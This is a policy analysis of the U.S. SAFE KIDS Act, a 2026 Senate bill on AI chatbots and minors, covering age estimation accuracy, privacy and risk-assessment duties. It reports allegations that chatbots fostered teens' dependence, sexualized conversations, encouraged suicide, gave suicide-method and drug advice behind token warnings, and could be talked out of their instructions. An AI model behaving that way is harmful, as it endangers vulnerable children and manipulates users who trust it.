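# The SAFE KIDS Act: Senator Curtis's bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbots

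## What the bill is and why it was proposed

The SAFE KIDS Act is a U.S. Senate bill that would give companies offering AI chatbots duties toward users under 18. Its full name is the *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act*. Senator John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, introduced it on June 23, 2026, for himself and Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California. The Senate numbered the bill S. 4855 and referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, on which Curtis sits (U.S. Senate, 2026).

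Neither chamber has passed the bill, and it will lapse if Congress does not act before the current term ends in early January 2027. In August 2026, the Commerce Committee moved parts of it into two other bills.

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require providers, meaning anyone who makes an AI chatbot available to a user in the United States, to determine which users are children. A provider would have to use age estimation technology and treat every user as a child until it had verified otherwise. Before opening the chatbot to children, it would have to assess the risks, put safeguards in place, publish a child safety policy and write a protocol for conversations in which a user seems to be in danger. It would also have to stop the chatbot from passing as a person or fostering dependence, and offer parents a set of controls. The bill would ban advertising to children, and would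 ban selling or sharing their personal information without a parent's consent. An independent auditor would examine each provider every year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the law, with penalties of $1,000 per violation per user for a missing safeguard and $10,000 for certain willful violations. The duties would begin 180 days after enactment.

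The bill leaves much of the detail open. The provider's own risk assessment would largely determine which safeguards it needs, and the FTC would write the standards for the auditors.

### Chatbots as advisers and as company

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue a conversation plausibly, one word or word fragment at a time. The company then trains the model further to make its replies helpful and pleasant. Nobody at the company writes or approves a reply before a child reads it, and two children who type the same sentence may get different answers. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and often on saved notes from earlier conversations, so it can bring up a quarrel that a child mentioned last week.

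Some AI products are designed for companionship from the start. Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021, and it let people talk with a large number of invented "Characters", most of which other users had made (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant that many teenagers first open for homework, but they can use the same text box to ask personal questions, such as whether anyone likes them.

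Teenagers can use a chatbot at any hour, without waiting for a friend to be free or worrying that a secret will be repeated at school. Its replies tend to be warm and long. This can be useful for a teenager who is too embarrassed to ask a parent about something, and Curtis and Schiff acknowledge that chatbots have educational benefits. But they worry about what happens when the habit deepens. The Office of Senator John Curtis' *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, which announced the bill, pointed to "kids' reliance on AI chatbots for emotional support and companionship".

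Gallup conducted the largest recent survey of young people's use of AI companions, questioning more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, published by 404 Media in November 2026, reported that 68% had asked AI for advice, 33% had used it as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used AI as a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have one. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this correlation does not show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people look for chatbots. The 33% is not an estimate for the children the bill would cover, because the sample includes adults up to 22 and many countries besides the United States.

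The best figures on American children's chatbot use come from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology. Oregon Public Broadcasting reported the nonprofit's newest survey in October 2026, in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows*. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds surveyed had used an AI chatbot or companion, although ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13.

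An earlier Common Sense Media survey, from spring 2025, asked more closely about companionship. In its nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 72% had tried an AI companion at least once, and one in three had used one for social interaction and relationships. That category includes romance, emotional support, role-playing and practicing conversation, so it counts a teenager who rehearsed a job interview alongside one who confides in a chatbot every night. I think these surveys together are good evidence that the behavior is common, but almost no evidence about how often it does harm.

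### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Two families turned a general worry about children and chatbots into a political cause. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a federal lawsuit against Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had close business ties to the startup. According to the newspaper Dawn's summary of her complaint, she alleged that Sewell had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the chatbot had drawn him into sexualized conversations and prompted him to kill himself.

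The defendants contested the claims. Google said it had not designed or managed Character.AI's product. Character.AI expressed sorrow at the death and added safety features. In court, it argued, among other things, that the Constitution protects chatbot output as speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go forward. That autumn Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18.

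In January 2026 the Associated Press (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court papers did not disclose. Clare Duffy of CNN counted four other cases and noted that the agreement included the two founders. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. That period ran out in the spring, and Harrison Dupré, writing in October, described the suit as settled. No jury heard the evidence, and no court has decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

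Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. On December 2, the company announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the consumer platform, including the brand, apps and AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The platform will keep operating under its new owner if the bankruptcy court approves the sale.

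The bankruptcy matters to the case for regulation because a lawsuit is a weak deterrent for a firm that may not survive long enough to pay. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. People with claims against the old company would then generally have to seek payment from what remains of it. But the bill's duties would fall on whoever makes the chatbot available, including the buyer.

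Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also argue that OpenAI could have ended such conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to do the same for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

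On the day the suit was filed, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In its answer to the complaint that November, it denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT and bypassed its protections, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. Both accounts concern the same transcripts, and a court will have to read them in full to judge between the two.

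The Raine case remains open, with no verdict on what ChatGPT did or did not cause. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI, including Adam's, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination puts the preliminary work of similar lawsuits, such as the exchange of evidence, before one judge, but does not decide who is right. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private suits from October 14 that the families' lawyers expect to join the coordinated cases.

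Garcia told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 that chatbots had manipulated and "sexually groomed" her son. After Adam's death, Schiff and Alex Padilla, the senators from the Raines' home state of California, urged the FTC to act. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) cites Adam's death in the background to the bill.

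### The law that already applies

Chatbot companies already have some legal duties toward children. The most specific come from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It covers online services directed to children under 13, and general services whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. Before collecting this information, operators must tell parents what they collect and get their verifiable consent. They must also let parents review the data and have it deleted. The FTC enforces the law, and state attorneys general can sue under it.

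The FTC also has much broader power under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Advertising a chatbot as safe for teenagers while knowing that it is not would be an obvious candidate. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Either test could apply to a harmful chatbot, but the FTC has to prove violations case by case and generally cannot collect civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

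In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to supply information about their companion chatbots for a study. It can issue such orders without accusing a company of anything. The agency asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they make money from engagement, how they enforce their age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations. The bill would impose duties on several of these subjects. For example, it would require providers to do the testing that the FTC could only ask about.

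Meanwhile, states have sued OpenAI under existing laws. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The suits also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and without taking adequate steps to find out which users were children.

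### The gap the sponsors want to close

Neither senator's press release mentions COPPA, but the bill's definitions show where the senators think that law falls short. COPPA stops protecting children when they turn 13. Sewell Setzer was 14 and Adam Raine was 16 when they died, so it covered neither of them. The SAFE KIDS Act borrows COPPA's definition of personal information but sets its own age line at 18, so it would also cover 13- to 17-year-olds. The operator of a general service has few duties under COPPA until it knows that a user is a child, which gives it some reason not to find out. The bill would instead apply the full set of duties to a provider that doesn't know whether a user is a child.

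Raising COPPA's age limit to 18 would not achieve what Curtis and Schiff want, because COPPA governs the information a company collects from a child. It does not cover a chatbot that claims to be conscious or urges a child to keep a secret from a parent. Section 5 can reach some of that conduct, but mostly after the harm has occurred, and it does not require a company to assess risks before release.

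Product liability and state consumer protection suits can already address harm to a 16-year-old without a new statute, and a large damages award might change company behavior faster than new federal rules. But more than two years after Garcia sued, neither her case nor the Raines' has produced a ruling on whether a chatbot caused a death, and other companies can learn little about what they must do from a private settlement on secret terms. The bill would still allow these suits, since complying with it would be no defense to them.

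Curtis and Schiff had already joined Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz in introducing a related bill, the CHATBOT Act, in April 2026. K-12 Dive describes it as a plan for family accounts through which parents would oversee chatbot use by children under 13. Utah's Deseret News presented the SAFE KIDS Act as building on that bill. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. The SAFE KIDS Act would let children keep using chatbots, including for company, but would make providers responsible for what their chatbots do in those conversations.

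## Deciding which chatbots are covered and which users are children

The U.S. Senate text of the SAFE KIDS Act defines an AI chatbot as a system that produces responses its provider has not fully determined in advance, and that accepts open-ended input, such as ordinary language, speech or images, and adapts its output to it. Any product that lets people converse with a large language model meets this definition. It doesn't matter how many users the product has or whether it is meant for children or for companionship, so a hobbyist's free app would have the same duties as ChatGPT.

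The definition does not cover a product that fits any of three exclusions. The first covers systems that people use only for customer service, for a business's "operational purposes", or for an organization's internal research and technical help, if the organization does not intend minors to use the internal tool. The second covers systems whose responses are "limited to contextualized replies". The third covers systems that cannot respond on a range of topics outside "a narrow specified purpose".

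The phrase "contextualized replies" is the weakest drafting in the definition. The bill does not define it, and the main definition already requires "context-responsive output", which seems to mean the same thing. Read literally, the exclusion could exempt ChatGPT, since everything ChatGPT writes is a reply to some context. A court would probably reject that reading, because judges try not to interpret one clause in a way that makes the rest of a statute meaningless, and the bill requires them to interpret "AI chatbot" broadly. The sponsors may have meant something like the short suggested answers in an email program. But a company with a borderline product could still argue that the exclusion covers it, and Congress could prevent that by adding a definition or an example.

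### Six products

Companion apps and general assistants such as ChatGPT are plainly chatbots under the bill, because they hold open-ended conversations on almost any subject and have no narrow purpose.

The bill excludes a shop's help bot if it is "used" only for customer service, but the text does not settle whether that depends on the shop's intention or on customers' behavior. Many help bots run on general language models, so a teenager could persuade one to write an essay. The condition about minors appears to apply only to internal tools, so a toy shop could run a help bot for children and still claim the exclusion.

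Math tutors are harder to classify. A program that can only solve and explain equations is outside the bill. But a newer tutor is likely to be a general language model instructed to stay on the subject, and a persistent child can often get such a model to ignore its instructions, so it is unclear whether the tutor is "unable" to discuss other topics. Suppose a child working on fractions writes that she is thinking of hurting herself. A tutor that responds with sympathy and a crisis line has shown some ability to go beyond math, while one that returns to the fractions fits the exclusion better. A company that wanted to stay outside the bill would therefore have some reason to build a tutor that doesn't respond to the child's distress. A tutor for every school subject would have a much weaker claim to a narrow purpose.

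The definition of a chatbot includes speech, so it covers a talking toy that runs on a language model. It doesn't cover a doll that plays recorded phrases, because the doll's maker determined every response in advance. Toys also expose a gap in the age rules, which classify an account by whether its holder is a child or an adult. The holder of a toy's account will usually be a parent, even if the person talking to the toy is six years old.

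When an app runs on another company's model, the app's developer is clearly a provider, because it makes the chatbot available to users. Whether the model company is also a provider is unclear. Its model fits the definition of a chatbot, and it arguably makes that model available to the child through the app, but it may have no account for the child and no way to offer parental controls. The bill requires a broad interpretation of "AI chatbot", but not of "provider". If both companies count, both may have to estimate the same child's age, because the bill does not divide the duties between them. If only the developer counts, even a two-person startup has to assess the risks of a model it cannot inspect. It is also unclear whether companies that publish models for anyone to download and run are providers.

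### Lobbying over definitions

Companies have already sought exemptions of this kind in the states. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law Oregon had just passed. The six bills resembled Oregon's law, but all except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. That could exempt the chatbots in Meta's social networks and Google's search engine, while a stand-alone competitor would have to comply.

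Several of the bills also limited the children's rules to users the company knew were minors. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's applied only to "an account holder who is a minor". Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, called such wording a "technical loophole". A company could have strong reasons to think a user was 13 and still not have to apply the children's rules, for example because the user had no account.

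Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. The company did not respond to Transformer's questions about its role in the exemptions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said tech lobbyists supply full bill texts and use proxy groups to suggest local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had seen no model bill but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The shared wording suggests coordination but does not establish who wrote it. Six months later, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, an NPR investigation by McQue (2026), again found tech companies seeking rules that would exempt some of their key products.

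There is also a reasonable case for exemptions. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, recommends clear definitions with exemptions. The maker of the math tutor, for example, might want an exemption because it cannot tell from the SAFE KIDS Act whether it has any duties.

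The SAFE KIDS Act contains neither of the exemptions in the state bills. A chatbot inside a social network or search engine would be covered, and a provider could not avoid its duties by staying ignorant of a user's age. But the bill does not define "contextualized replies", so a large company might still get some of what it sought in the states by arguing that its embedded assistant only replies in the context of the surrounding page.

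### From unknown user to verified adult

Section 3 of the bill treats every user as a child by default, so someone who never signs in or who declines every age check would stay in the children's version of the chatbot.

The provider then has to use age estimation technology, which infers whether an account holder is probably a child or an adult. This produces an age signal, which is machine-readable information about whether the user has reached 18. The signal need not be more precise than that, so it may not distinguish an 8-year-old from a 17-year-old, even though another part of the bill refers to what a child "of the same age as the user" would reasonably believe.

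The provider must normally treat the signal as correct, but an adult signal is easier to override than a child signal. If the signal indicates an adult, the provider must still treat the user as a child when it knows, or reasonably should have known, that the user is one. If the signal indicates a child, the provider may treat the user as an adult only when it actually knows that the user is 18 or older. For example, a conversation about eighth-grade homework might be enough to override an adult signal, but one about mortgages could not override a child signal.

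A provider may also use a signal from an app store or operating system, such as one based on the age a parent entered when setting up a phone, but only if it has no information that conflicts with the signal. If two signals conflict, the one indicating the younger age applies. This rule protects a child whose phone wrongly identifies her as an adult if something else indicates her real age, but not a child who borrows a parent's tablet and behaves much as the parent would.

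The provider must also recheck every account "periodically", at intervals that the bill leaves open. The rechecks must use the provider's age estimation technology, which undermines the option to rely on an app store. The bill's heading presents app store signals as an alternative to estimation, but the duty to implement estimation has no exception for providers that choose the alternative. A small developer that relies on those signals might therefore still have to pay for an estimation system. A toy maker that treats every user as a child would also have to estimate ages, even though it would not use the results.

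Finally, a provider can satisfy all of section 3 by showing, to the FTC's satisfaction, that its age assurance framework meets the requirements of a "substantially similar" foreign, federal or state law. This would spare international companies from building a separate system for the United States. But the bill does not specify how similar the other law must be. For example, the FTC would have to decide whether a law is similar enough if it treats users as adults until something suggests otherwise, which is the reverse of section 3's central default.

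### "Verified" and "estimated"

The default ends only when the provider has "verified" that a user is an adult under "the standards of this section", but the section contains no standards for verification, only rules about estimation. In the industry, verification usually means checking evidence such as a passport, while estimation means making an informed guess.

The more coherent reading of "verified" is that an adult signal is enough. If the word required something like a passport, an adult signal could never move anyone out of the children's version, and estimation would have almost no purpose. This reading also fits the requirement to treat signals as the user's actual age range, and it gives some purpose to the exception for adult signals that the provider has reason to doubt. Under it, most adults would never need to show a document. Those whom the technology mistook for children probably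 would, because the provider needs actual knowledge of their age before it can move them out of the children's version.

ChatGPT already works roughly like this. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, moves it into a version with teen protections. An adult can then verify their age by taking a live selfie or uploading an identity document through Persona, an outside company. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, but the bill would require periodic estimation for "each user account", with no exception for verified users.

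### Outside vendors and the ban on sharing

Section 3 allows a provider to hire another company to estimate ages, though the provider remains liable. It also forbids the provider to "share or sell" age estimation data to any other entity. Under the ordinary meaning of "share," these rules conflict, because a vendor that estimates age from selfies has to receive the selfies.

Under the bill's definitions, sending a selfie to a vendor for an age check does not count as "sharing" personal information. The bill defines sharing as passing information on for cross-context behavioral advertising, which targets people using information about their activity on different companies' services. Sending the selfie is also not selling, as long as the provider receives nothing of value for the data.

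But the same definition makes the ban much narrower than it appears. A provider could give age data to a third party for free, for a purpose other than advertising, without "sharing" it under that definition. A separate rule that providers may use the data only for age estimation would probably prevent most of these transfers. It would be safer to explicitly permit disclosure to an age-check vendor and bind the vendor to the same limits. As written, the limits apply directly to the provider. They would affect the vendor only through its contract with the provider and the provider's fear of liability.

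### How accurate age estimation is

The bill sets no accuracy standard, so which users are treated as children depends largely on the technology a provider picks and how cautiously it sets the cut-off. An FTC reporting system would collect complaints about "significant failures of age assurance", but the bill doesn't define "significant".

Estimating age from faces has the best public evidence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, continually tests algorithms that developers submit. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices, with records of each person's age. Its August 2025 update compares 33 algorithms.

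Under a policy called Challenge-25, a company accepts only people whom the software judges to be at least 25 and asks everyone else for further proof. A cutoff of 18 would let through many 17-year-olds who look slightly old for their age. The bill neither requires nor clearly forbids a cutoff above 18.

With a cut-off age of 25, an algorithm from the company Regula let through 0.3% of under-18s in photographs from immigration offices, which tied for the lowest share, and stopped 12.6% of adults. The median algorithm let through 2.3% of under-18s, and the worst let through 29.3%. Lowering the cut-off to 22 reduced the share of adults that Regula's algorithm stopped to 6.9%, but raised the share of under-18s it let through to 2.1%.

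These percentages are weighted averages, and they hide higher error rates among users close to 18, where the bill would most need accuracy. At the same cut-off, Regula's algorithm let through 0.1% of 14-year-olds but 2.4% of 17-year-olds. Errors also differed by sex and region of birth. The algorithm let through about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, compared with 1.3% of those born in East Asia and almost no 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. The figure for adults gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. A chatbot with many users in their early twenties would stop a larger share of its adults, because those users look under 25 more often than older adults do.

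Officials also took the immigration office photographs against a plain background, in better conditions than a teenager's bedroom would offer. The border photographs, which officers took with a webcam, are probably closer to what a chatbot company would receive. NIST (2026) notes that they often have poor lighting and heads turned away from the camera. Hanaoka and colleagues found more false acceptances with lower-quality photographs. They did not test makeup, disguises or attempts to show the camera someone else's face, but in a one-minute video of one co-author, the age estimates tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

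They also tested the algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken almost daily since 2000. The algorithms in the original evaluation consistently overestimated his age, often by about five years. If this happens with teenagers too, rechecking accounts will help less, because a 16-year-old whom the software consistently estimates to be 25 would pass every time.

Face estimation is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false acceptance rate under Challenge-25 in NIST's May 2026 results, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. Regula's earlier 0.3% is a different measure, a weighted average, so it does not contradict this ranking. In the same update, an algorithm from Entrust wrongly rejected 6.0% of adult women and 12.8% of adult men, respectively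 the lowest and second-lowest rates in the evaluation so far.

### Estimating age from behavior and speech

Chatbot companies can also estimate age without a photograph. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced such a system for ChatGPT in January 2026. The system bases its estimate on the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, their patterns of use and how long the account has existed. OpenAI acknowledges that the system makes mistakes.

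The only public figure for those mistakes is secondhand. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people. The report does not describe how OpenAI measured the rate, and the system may have improved since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described the opposite error, adults who were placed in teen mode, but gave no rate.

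Researchers are also trying to infer age from conversation alone, without using faces, devices or account details. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes a system in which a language model first determines whether a stretch of dialogue calls for an age check. If so, it estimates whether the speaker is under 18, gives a confidence score and cites evidence from the conversation. Checking only when the dialogue prompts it would limit how often a company examines its users, but it would not satisfy the bill by itself because providers would have to estimate age for every account.

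For a talking toy, the obvious evidence of a user's age is their voice. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models that accept audio on two collections of recordings of children under 13. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model that answered judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18.

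The models were also inconsistent. Each sometimes classified the same recording as both under 13 and over 18. One gave yes-or-no answers about an age threshold that contradicted its own numerical estimates. Another was replaced by a successor that refused almost every question about age. These were general-purpose models, and a specialized voice system might perform differently, but the results show why a toy maker should test its whole product and retest it whenever a supplier changes the model.

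### What the error rates would mean for a million users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them children, and its system misses 5% of the children and flags 10% of the adults as children. These rates were chosen for easy arithmetic. The system would miss 5,000 of the 100,000 children and flag the other 95,000. It would also flag 90,000 of the 900,000 adults, so almost half of the 185,000 flagged users would be adults.

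In general, if *p* is the share of users who are children, *m* the share of children missed and *f* the share of adults flagged, then the share of flagged users who are adults is:

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f+p(1-m)}$$

The table repeats the calculation with measured rates, still assuming that 10% of users are children. The rates for faces come from the weighted averages in Hanaoka and colleagues, and the rate for ChatGPT comes from The Decoder.

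| System | Children missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates (5% and 10%) | 5,000 | 90,000 | 49% |
| Regula's face estimation, cut-off 25 (0.3% and 12.6%) | 300 | 113,400 | 53% |
| Regula's face estimation, cut-off 22 (2.1% and 6.9%) | 2,100 | 62,100 | 39% |
| Least effective face algorithm, cut-off 25 (29.3% and 4.8%) | 29,300 | 43,200 | 38% |
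| ChatGPT's reported rate (12% of minors missed) | 12,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

With a cut-off of 25, Regula's software misses very few children, but more than half of the users it flags are adults, mostly because the example has nine adults for every child. If 30% of an app's users were children, the assumed error rates would make adults only about 20% of those flagged. If all of the children in the example were 17, the software would miss 2,400 of them rather than 300.

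The calculation assumes that everyone takes the check. Under the bill, adults who refused would stay in the children's version along with those the software had misjudged, so the number of adults there could be much larger. The bill would impose penalties for failing to protect a child but none for wrongly treating an adult as one, which gives providers a reason to choose a high cut-off. Ad-supported companies also have a reason to choose a lower one, because the ban on advertising to children means they would lose some revenue for each adult in the children's version.

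### The privacy objection

In this example, the company has to check a million people to find 100,000 children. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users and argues that legislators are copying a failed policy from social media. She calls forcing chatbots to collect personal information "a backwards approach to protecting children". Bagchi, of the Chamber of Progress, told Transformer that there was no way to verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in 2025, but an adult may want to ask a chatbot about a divorce or an illness without handing over a photograph of their face.

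Estimating age from behavior doesn't require a photograph, but the system may examine conversations for signs of age, and people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. A system that cites its evidence could also leave a record of why it thought a user was 15, including remarks about her school or her parents. The bill adds to the pressure to examine conversations, because a provider must act if it "reasonably should have known" that a user was a child. The bill does protect end-to-end encrypted content, which the provider cannot read, and would not require companies to weaken that encryption.

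Supporters of age checks can reply that chatbot companies usually have users' conversations already and can estimate age without keeping much more data. Hanaoka and colleagues note that face estimation can work without storing the photograph or any biometric data derived from it. For OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. This is less intrusive than a company building its own archive of passports, but a breach at Persona before deletion would still expose sensitive images.

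Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead. Congress would require operating systems to offer a setting that a parent could turn on once per device, during setup or later. The device would then signal to apps and websites that the user was underage. Those with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block flagged users from that content. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbots would not have to collect any more information.

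The flag's main weakness is that it depends on a parent knowing about it and turning it on. A 14-year-old with an unflagged phone would count as an adult, whereas the SAFE KIDS Act would count her as a child until some evidence suggested otherwise. Any app or website could also check the flag to find out that a child was using the device, which is sensitive information. Still, the proposal is compatible with the part of the bill that lets providers use signals from operating systems. Congress could use the flag to reduce the number of face and document checks without relying on it alone.

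The bill's data limits address part of the privacy objection. Providers could not use age estimation data for other purposes, such as using an age-check selfie to train a model or choose advertisements. They also could not sell the data or keep it longer than reasonably necessary for compliance. They would have to protect it against unauthorized access and use industry-standard encryption when transmitting it.

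The bill's limits on age data leave gaps. The bill sets no deletion deadline, and a company could argue that rechecks and annual audits require it to keep data for years. The bill also does not define "age estimation data". If the term includes the conversations that a behavior-based system examines, a provider could not use them to answer the user. If it includes the age signal, a provider could not use that signal to apply the safeguards the bill requires. Congress presumably intends neither result, but under a narrower reading, it is unclear how much of the information behind an age estimate is protected.

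The bill also gives adults who are mistaken for children no right to correct the error. A provider "may" treat a flagged user as an adult once it actually knows the user's age, but it does not have to offer users a way to prove their age. An adult who lacks an identity document or a working camera could remain in the children's version indefinitely, and the provider would still comply with the bill.

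## Assessing risks and blocking harmful content before release

Section 4 of the U.S. Senate text would require providers to conduct a documented, "comprehensive" risk assessment of every chatbot available to children. This would cover almost every public chatbot, because the bill treats unverified users as children.

The assessment must identify child safety risks, meaning any reasonably foreseeable risk of a covered harm to a child. Covered harms include physical harm (suicide and self-harm among them), sexual exploitation, threats of violence, financial harm, and severe psychological harm such as an eating disorder or depression. Unlawful discrimination and highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy also count. Use of the chatbot must have "proximately caused" the harm, meaning the connection is close enough to hold someone legally responsible.

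The provider must consider how likely covered harms are, how risks differ by age and stage of development, children's known vulnerabilities, data from actual use, and relevant research and regulatory guidance. A new product has no data from actual use, so its provider would have to rely on data from a pilot or similar products. Age differences are harder to handle because a reply that suits a 16-year-old may not suit an 8-year-old, and the provider's age signal may show only that a user is under 18. The provider could design its safeguards for the youngest users, which would frustrate older ones, or estimate ages more precisely than the bill requires.

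The assessment is due before the provider first offers the chatbot to children, before it releases a "materially different feature or version", and every year after the first release. There is good evidence for reassessing updates, since a new version can be less safe than the last. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results from KORA, an open-source child safety benchmark (a standard set of tests). OpenAI's score rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but the later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 lost some of that gain.

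But the bill doesn't define "materially different". A new model or a voice mode would probably qualify, while a small adjustment to an existing model might not. It is also unclear whether an app's developer has "updated" anything if the app runs on another company's model and that company replaces the model.

The bill is unclear about when providers must first assess chatbots that are already on the market. It covers these chatbots from its effective date, but a provider cannot assess ChatGPT before offering it to children, because children already use it. The sensible reading is that the provider must finish its assessment within the 180 days before the law takes effect. A company could argue instead that only the annual assessment applies, and that it is due on the anniversary of the chatbot's first release, perhaps many months after the law takes effect. One sentence setting a deadline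 for the first assessment of existing products would fix this.

### Mitigating risks and publishing them

Before release, the provider must put in place measures that "reasonably mitigate any child safety risk". It doesn't have to eliminate risk, but the bill gives no test of what is reasonable. The *SAFE KIDS Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Senator John Curtis' office, describes a narrower duty to mitigate "identified" risks. A provider that overlooked an obvious danger would violate the duty in the bill's text, but might not violate the one in the summary. The bill's text is the better rule because it doesn't reward companies for a careless assessment.

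The bill's examples of safeguards are usage reminders, disclosures, warnings, risk prompts and "other protective design features". Warnings are the weakest of these. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of ChatGPT's conversations with researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers in 2025. The chatbot typically warned against the risky activity and then gave a detailed, personalized plan for it. A provider could add more warnings to such a product as a safeguard, but they would do little to protect users.

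The provider must also publish a child safety policy on its website. The policy must disclose how the provider assesses risks, any child safety risks it has identified and what it has done about them, its content rules, and its parental settings, with training materials. The FTC would keep a public page linking to each policy. Parents could use the policies to compare products, and outside researchers could check whether a company's tests support its claims.

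Publication also has drawbacks. A company that must publish every risk it identifies has some reason to describe the risks vaguely, because plaintiffs' lawyers can read them. Specific disclosures could also help people get around the safeguards, for example by revealing that a filter weakens after twenty messages. The bill lets providers redact such information from the public summaries of their annual audits, but has no similar provision for the child safety policy. It also sets no deadline for updating the policy when a provider discovers a new risk.

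### The banned content

Section 4(a)(2)(C) forbids a provider to "knowingly or recklessly" make available to a child a chatbot that generates content that:

- promotes or meaningfully encourages eating disorders, disordered eating or extreme weight loss;
- encourages unlawful activities or gives instructions for them;
- encourages, or gives instructions for, activities that may be lawful for adults but pose a risk of a covered harm to a child;
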